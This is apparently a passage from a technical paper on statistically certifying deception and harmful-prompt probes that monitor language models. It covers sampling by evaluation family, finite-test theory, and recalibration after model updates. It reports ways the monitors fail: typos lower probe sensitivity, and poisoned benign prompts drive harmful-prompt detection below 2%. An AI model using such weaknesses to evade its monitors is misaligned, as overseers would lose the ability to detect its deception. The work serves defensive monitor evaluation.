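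Ordinary typing errors can also lower sensitivity. When David and colleagues added an average of 3.3 errors to each prompt, the linear probe's sensitivity fell from 97.4% to 85.4% at the same 1% false positive rate. A typo strongly changes the activations at that point in the text, but the effect mostly fades within about ten tokens. Adding a fixed 30-token passage after the user's message and training the probe to read the end of that passage reduced the drop to 0.6 percentage points. This also raised average sensitivity on the seven held-out datasets, but only from 38.9% to 47.2%. A probe that reads a different position is a new candidate and would need its own certificate.

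Leave-one-dataset-out results can't provide that certificate, because each of the 29 tests uses a different probe, trained on a different set of 28 datasets. A company would normally deploy a probe trained on all 29, so none of them could be used to test that probe on unseen data.

### Why the family is the unit of sampling

Suppose a team tests a fixed probe on $F$ randomly chosen evaluation families with $n$ deceptive transcripts each. Let $\tau$ be the standard deviation of the probe's true sensitivity across families, and let $\sigma^2$ be the average variance of a single hit or miss within a family. The variance of the probe's average score is

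$$\frac{\tau^2}{F} + \frac{\sigma^2}{Fn}.$$

Adding transcripts to each family shrinks only the second term. Across the seven mixed datasets in the typo study, sensitivity had a standard deviation of about 37 points. If new families vary as much, testing ten of them leaves a standard error of about 12 points, even with unlimited transcripts.

The team can instead bound $p$, the share of all families on which the probe meets a target such as 75% sensitivity, as in the earlier example with 28 families. If the probe meets the target on all ten of ten randomly chosen families, the one-sided 95% lower bound on $p$ is about 0.74, because $0.74^{10}$ is about 5%. If it misses the target on one of the ten, the bound falls to about 0.61.

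This calculation assumes that the team knows whether the probe meets the target on each family, but the team has only a sample of transcripts from each. Suppose that when the probe misses the target on a family, it passes the team's test at most 5% of the time. The overall pass rate is then at most $p + 0.05(1-p)$. If the lower bound on the pass rate is 0.74, then $p$ is at least $(0.74-0.05)/0.95$, or about 0.73, so imperfect testing lowers the bound by only about one percentage point here.

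The bound also holds if the probe misses everything in the remaining 27% of families. A 75% target therefore guarantees an average sensitivity of only about 55% (0.73 × 0.75) across all families.

The bound isn't valid if the team picks the families by hand. Suppose there are 100 families in real use, and the probe works on only the ten that have public benchmarks. A team that tests those ten will always see ten successes and report a lower bound of 74%, when the true share is 10%. The 5% error rate assumes random sampling, so it doesn't apply when the team chooses families because they were available or came to mind.

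A team can sometimes make a list to sample from. A company with 400 business customers could treat each customer's traffic as a family and draw ten customers at random, provided it hadn't used their data to build or choose the probe. The certificate would cover the 400 customers on the list, but not customers who joined later or a kind of deception absent from the sampled transcripts.

### When finite tests can cover a whole task family

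Wu, Sima and Szpankowski (2026), in *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests*, ask when a limited number of tests can show how a model performs in many environments at once. Their theory makes strong assumptions: the model stays fixed during testing, each test gives a loss between 0 and 1, and the evaluator knows how likely every input is in every environment. They aim to estimate the average loss in each of the $m$ environments to within $\varepsilon$, with at most a $\delta$ chance that any estimate misses this tolerance.

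If the environments have no inputs in common, tests in one give no information about the others, and the total number of tests grows in proportion to $m$. If they overlap, the evaluator can draw all the test inputs from one distribution $q$ and reuse them. To estimate the average loss in environment $p_i$, the evaluator multiplies the loss on each input $z$ by $p_i(z)/q(z)$, which corrects for how often $q$ produces that input. The estimate becomes noisy if some of these weights are very large. The main condition therefore concerns

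$$V = \inf_q \max_i \chi^2(p_i\|q), \qquad \chi^2(p\|q) = \mathbb{E}_{z\sim q}\left[\left(\frac{p(z)}{q(z)} - 1\right)^2\right].$$

This number is small when one distribution covers every environment reasonably well. Wu and colleagues prove that a number of tests proportional to

$$\frac{(1+V)\ln(m/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}$$

is enough, so the cost grows only with the logarithm of the number of environments if $V$ stays bounded.

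For example, suppose there are 1,000 environments, and each draws evenly from a different half of the same large set of inputs. Let $q$ draw evenly from the whole set. Each weight is then either 0 or 2, and $V$ is at most 1. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 2,100 tests are enough to estimate the loss in all 1,000 environments to within 10 points with 95% confidence. Testing each environment separately would take about 530 tests per environment, or 530,000 in total. The theory can also cover infinitely many environments if a finite number of them approximate the rest closely enough.

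Real evaluation families rarely meet these conditions. Nobody knows exactly how likely a given prompt is in honest or deceptive use, so a team can't calculate the weights. An unforeseen family may also contain transcripts that the team's sampling would never produce, which no weights can correct for. Wu and colleagues assume a fully specified task family and leave partly known families to future work.

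They also prove that finite tests can't rule out rare failures in general, even for simple systems. Suppose a system takes 40-bit inputs, of which there are about 1.1 trillion. It may be perfect, or it may fail on one block of 101 consecutive inputs in an unknown place. An evaluator with 2.7 billion queries would find the block at most a quarter of the time. If the queries missed it, the results would be the same as for a perfect system, and no single estimate of the number of failures is within 50 of both 0 and 101. The evaluator therefore can't certify that the system never fails without knowing something about how its behaviour on one input relates to its behaviour on others. A bound on the average failure rate is still possible, since that rate is only about 1 in 11 billion even if the block exists.

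### Recalibration, fresh labels or a narrower claim

After a model update, the fix that takes the least work is to run the stored benign prompts through the new model and reset the threshold. In the first nine cases of the update study, resetting it on 1,000 stored prompts brought the average false positive rate back to between 0.98% and 1.02%. This works only if the prompts still represent the benign population and attackers can't alter them. When the researchers replaced ten of the 1,000 with harmful prompts that the probe scored highly, the new threshold caught less than 2% of harmful prompts.

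Resetting the threshold after a model update can make a sensitivity certificate false. The probe for Mistral 7B originally caught 39.6% of harmful prompts. After the update, it caught 79.1% with the old threshold, so any correct certificate that it caught at least some share of harmful prompts remained true. With the new threshold, it caught 35.1%, which is below the minimum of about 37.8% that would typically appear in a certificate based on 2,000 harmful prompts.

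The team therefore needs a new sensitivity bound, but it may not need new labels. For a harmful-prompt probe, the old labels still apply because whether a prompt asks for something harmful doesn't depend on the model. The team can run its certification prompts through the new model and compute another exact bound, provided it hasn't revised the probe in response to earlier results on those prompts and the prompts are absent from the new model's training data. Overlap with the training data is easy to miss. Before one of their safety-training runs, the researchers removed every conversation that opened with a prompt from their data splits, but they later found such prompts further into 810 of the 6,400 conversations they had used.

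A deception probe usually needs newly labeled transcripts when the model is updated. Under the definition used by Hollinsworth and colleagues, a statement is deceptive only if the model believes it to be false, and an updated model may have different beliefs and tell different lies. If the team issues a 95% certificate for every release, each certificate has its own 5% chance of being wrong. To promise that all of them are correct, the team has to divide the allowed error chance among the releases, as it would for repeated attempts at certification.

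When new labels aren't available, the team can limit its claim to the model version, prompt format and population that it tested. It can also lower the bound to allow for a known change in the population. If two populations differ by a total variation distance of $\eta$, any probe's sensitivity differs between them by at most $\eta$, so the team can subtract $\eta$ from the bound. For example, the earlier probe caught every case in eight equally common families and none in the other two, and its certificate was 72%. If the two missed families grow from 20% to 50% of deceptive transcripts, the distance is 0.3 and the certificate falls to 42%, which is still below the new true sensitivity of 50%. But the team needs to know how common each family has become among deceptive transcripts, and estimating that usually takes new labels too.
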